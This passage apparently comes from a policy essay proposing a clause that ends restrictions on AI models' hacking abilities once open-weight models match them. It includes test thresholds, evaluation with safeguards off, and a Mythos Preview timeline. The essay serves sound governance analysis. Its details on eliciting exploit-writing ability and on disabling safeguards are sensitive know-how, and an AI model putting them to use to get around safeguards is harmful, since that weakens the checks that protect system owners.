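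In both cases the public got a model without the ability that had caused the alarm. A general release that filters out exploits changes little for a maintainer who needs to prove that a flaw is real, so the capability embargo in effect continues. After parity, the middle course should go further. The developer should stop choosing recipients by what they protect and let anyone who proves their identity use the hacking ability on systems they own or have permission to test. The developer should still log requests and block plainly criminal ones, such as requests for ransomware.

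This answers much of the argument on both sides. Identity checks supply some of the context that Uren says a model lacks, since a registered testing firm with a named client is easier to trust than an anonymous prompt. Attackers who want privacy will use open-weight models, as they already can. The developer doesn't have to match the weakest safeguards in the industry. The remaining burden falls on defenders who can't share their requests with a supplier or count on keeping their access.

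### A specimen clause

A developer could publish something like this on the first day of a restriction on hacking ability:

1. The restriction starts when the first outside organisation gets the model and ends 168 days later. A newer model does not restart the count for anything the older one could already do.
2. An open-weight model is comparable if anyone can download its weights and it achieves at least 80% of the restricted model's result on both of two tests. One is the average number of steps it completes in a simulated attack on a company network, over at least 40 attempts. The other is the number of recently disclosed flaws for which it writes an exploit that runs code of its choice. Several open-weight models working together count as one.
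3. An outside evaluator, named in advance, runs both tests and publishes the result within 21 days of the weights coming out. It tests the strongest version that recipients have, with the safeguards off. It may spend up to $100,000 on tools, instructions and further training for the open-weight model.
4. If the evaluator finds the model comparable, the restriction ends 14 days later. The developer may keep it for up to 30 more days if the evaluator agrees and both publish their reasons.
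5. The restriction also ends if a national cybersecurity agency confirms that several unconnected criminal groups are using a comparable ability.
6. The developer may extend the restriction once, by up to 60 days, if no comparable open-weight model is public and recipients have listed fixes that will ship in that time. It publishes the number of fixes and later reports how many shipped.
7. When the restriction ends, anyone who proves their identity can use the ability on systems they are authorised to test. Monitoring and misuse filters continue until the developer announces a separate decision about them.

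The numbers are judgment calls. The 168 days match the 24 weeks in Landolt and colleagues' game and fall near the middle of the four to seven months that open-weight models have recently taken to catch up. The 80% margin is there because a slightly worse model may still be good enough for crime. A stricter margin would keep the restriction in place longer.

Making 40 attempts reduces the effect of luck. Suppose one model finishes an attack three times in ten on average and another only once in ten. If each gets ten attempts, the weaker model will match or beat the stronger one about 19% of the time, and an evaluator could easily call them equal. With 40 attempts each, that chance falls below 2%. AISI calculated that a full-length run of Claude Opus costs $85, so the extra runs would cost a few thousand dollars.

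The flaws in the exploit test have to be recent because the answers to older ones may be in the models' training data. OpenAI worried about this after Astra's perfect score, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. The $100,000 budget matches what Epoch AI spent getting GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, and a well-funded gang could afford it. Similarly, under its own framework, OpenAI tests its models at the high end of the effort it expects from attackers.

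Leaving the safeguards on would also distort the comparison. TechInformed notes that the American models in the K3 evaluation ran with system-level safeguards disabled, although the public versions have them. That setting is right for this purpose, because the restriction covers what the models can do without safeguards.

The clause can still fail. The developer picks the tests and could choose a network on which its own model excels. The evaluator depends on the developer for access to the restricted model. A small institute could also miss its 21-day deadline if two open-weight models came out in the same month.

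### What would have happened to Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps of AISI's 32-step attack and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). The clause's 80% margin would therefore have required an open-weight model to average about 17.6 steps.

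| Date | Day | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | 90 | The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, averaged 11 steps, half as far as Mythos Preview |
| 27 July | 111 | Moonshot's target date for publishing K3, which averaged 17 steps |
| 5 August | 120 | K3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking |
| Late August | About 140 | Z.ai published GLM-5.3 |
| 22 September | 168 | The clause's default end |
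| 29 September | 175 | Anthropic's researchers wrote that comparable models had arrived |
| 4 November | 211 | Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5 |

A 90-day or 120-day limit would have released the ability while attackers had nothing like it. K3 reached 77% of Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps on the simulated network attack, but it would have failed the exploit test because it never ran code of its choice on ExploitBench. A clause with only the network test and a 75% margin would have ended the restriction in August because of a model that couldn't do what Anthropic was most worried about. The 22-step average may also be too low a bar, since some testers had only an early version of Mythos Preview. K3 reached only 60% of the 28.5 steps that the best American models completed in July.

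Whether an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview before November depends on how GLM-5.3 is judged. Anthropic's researchers accepted it as comparable, although they had some reason not to, since the company was selling restricted access to something better. But GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index, and a gap on that index can't be converted into the clause's 80% figure. Most likely, one open-weight model came close enough in late August and another clearly caught up on 4 November.

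Under the clause, the difference would have mattered less than it seems. The evaluator would have had until mid or late September to report on GLM-5.3, and the 14 days' notice would have run to about 22 September or a little later, when the restriction was due to end anyway. A finding that the two were comparable would mainly have ruled out an extension. If the evaluator had found GLM-5.3 not quite good enough, Anthropic could have extended the restriction to 21 November. K3.1 Pro wouldn't have shortened the extension, because the evaluator's report on that model wouldn't have been due until 25 November.

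Anthropic's actual timetable was faster than the clause in one respect and slower in another. It put a filtered version of a stronger model on general sale on 9 June, day 63. But in December it still limited exploit writing to vetted organisations, weeks after the clause's latest deadline for abilities at Mythos Preview's level. Mythos 5.2's additional abilities would have had a later deadline. A developer can't easily release only part of a model's skill, but it can release an older model. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to everyone who proved their identity and kept Mythos 5.2 for the vetted tiers.
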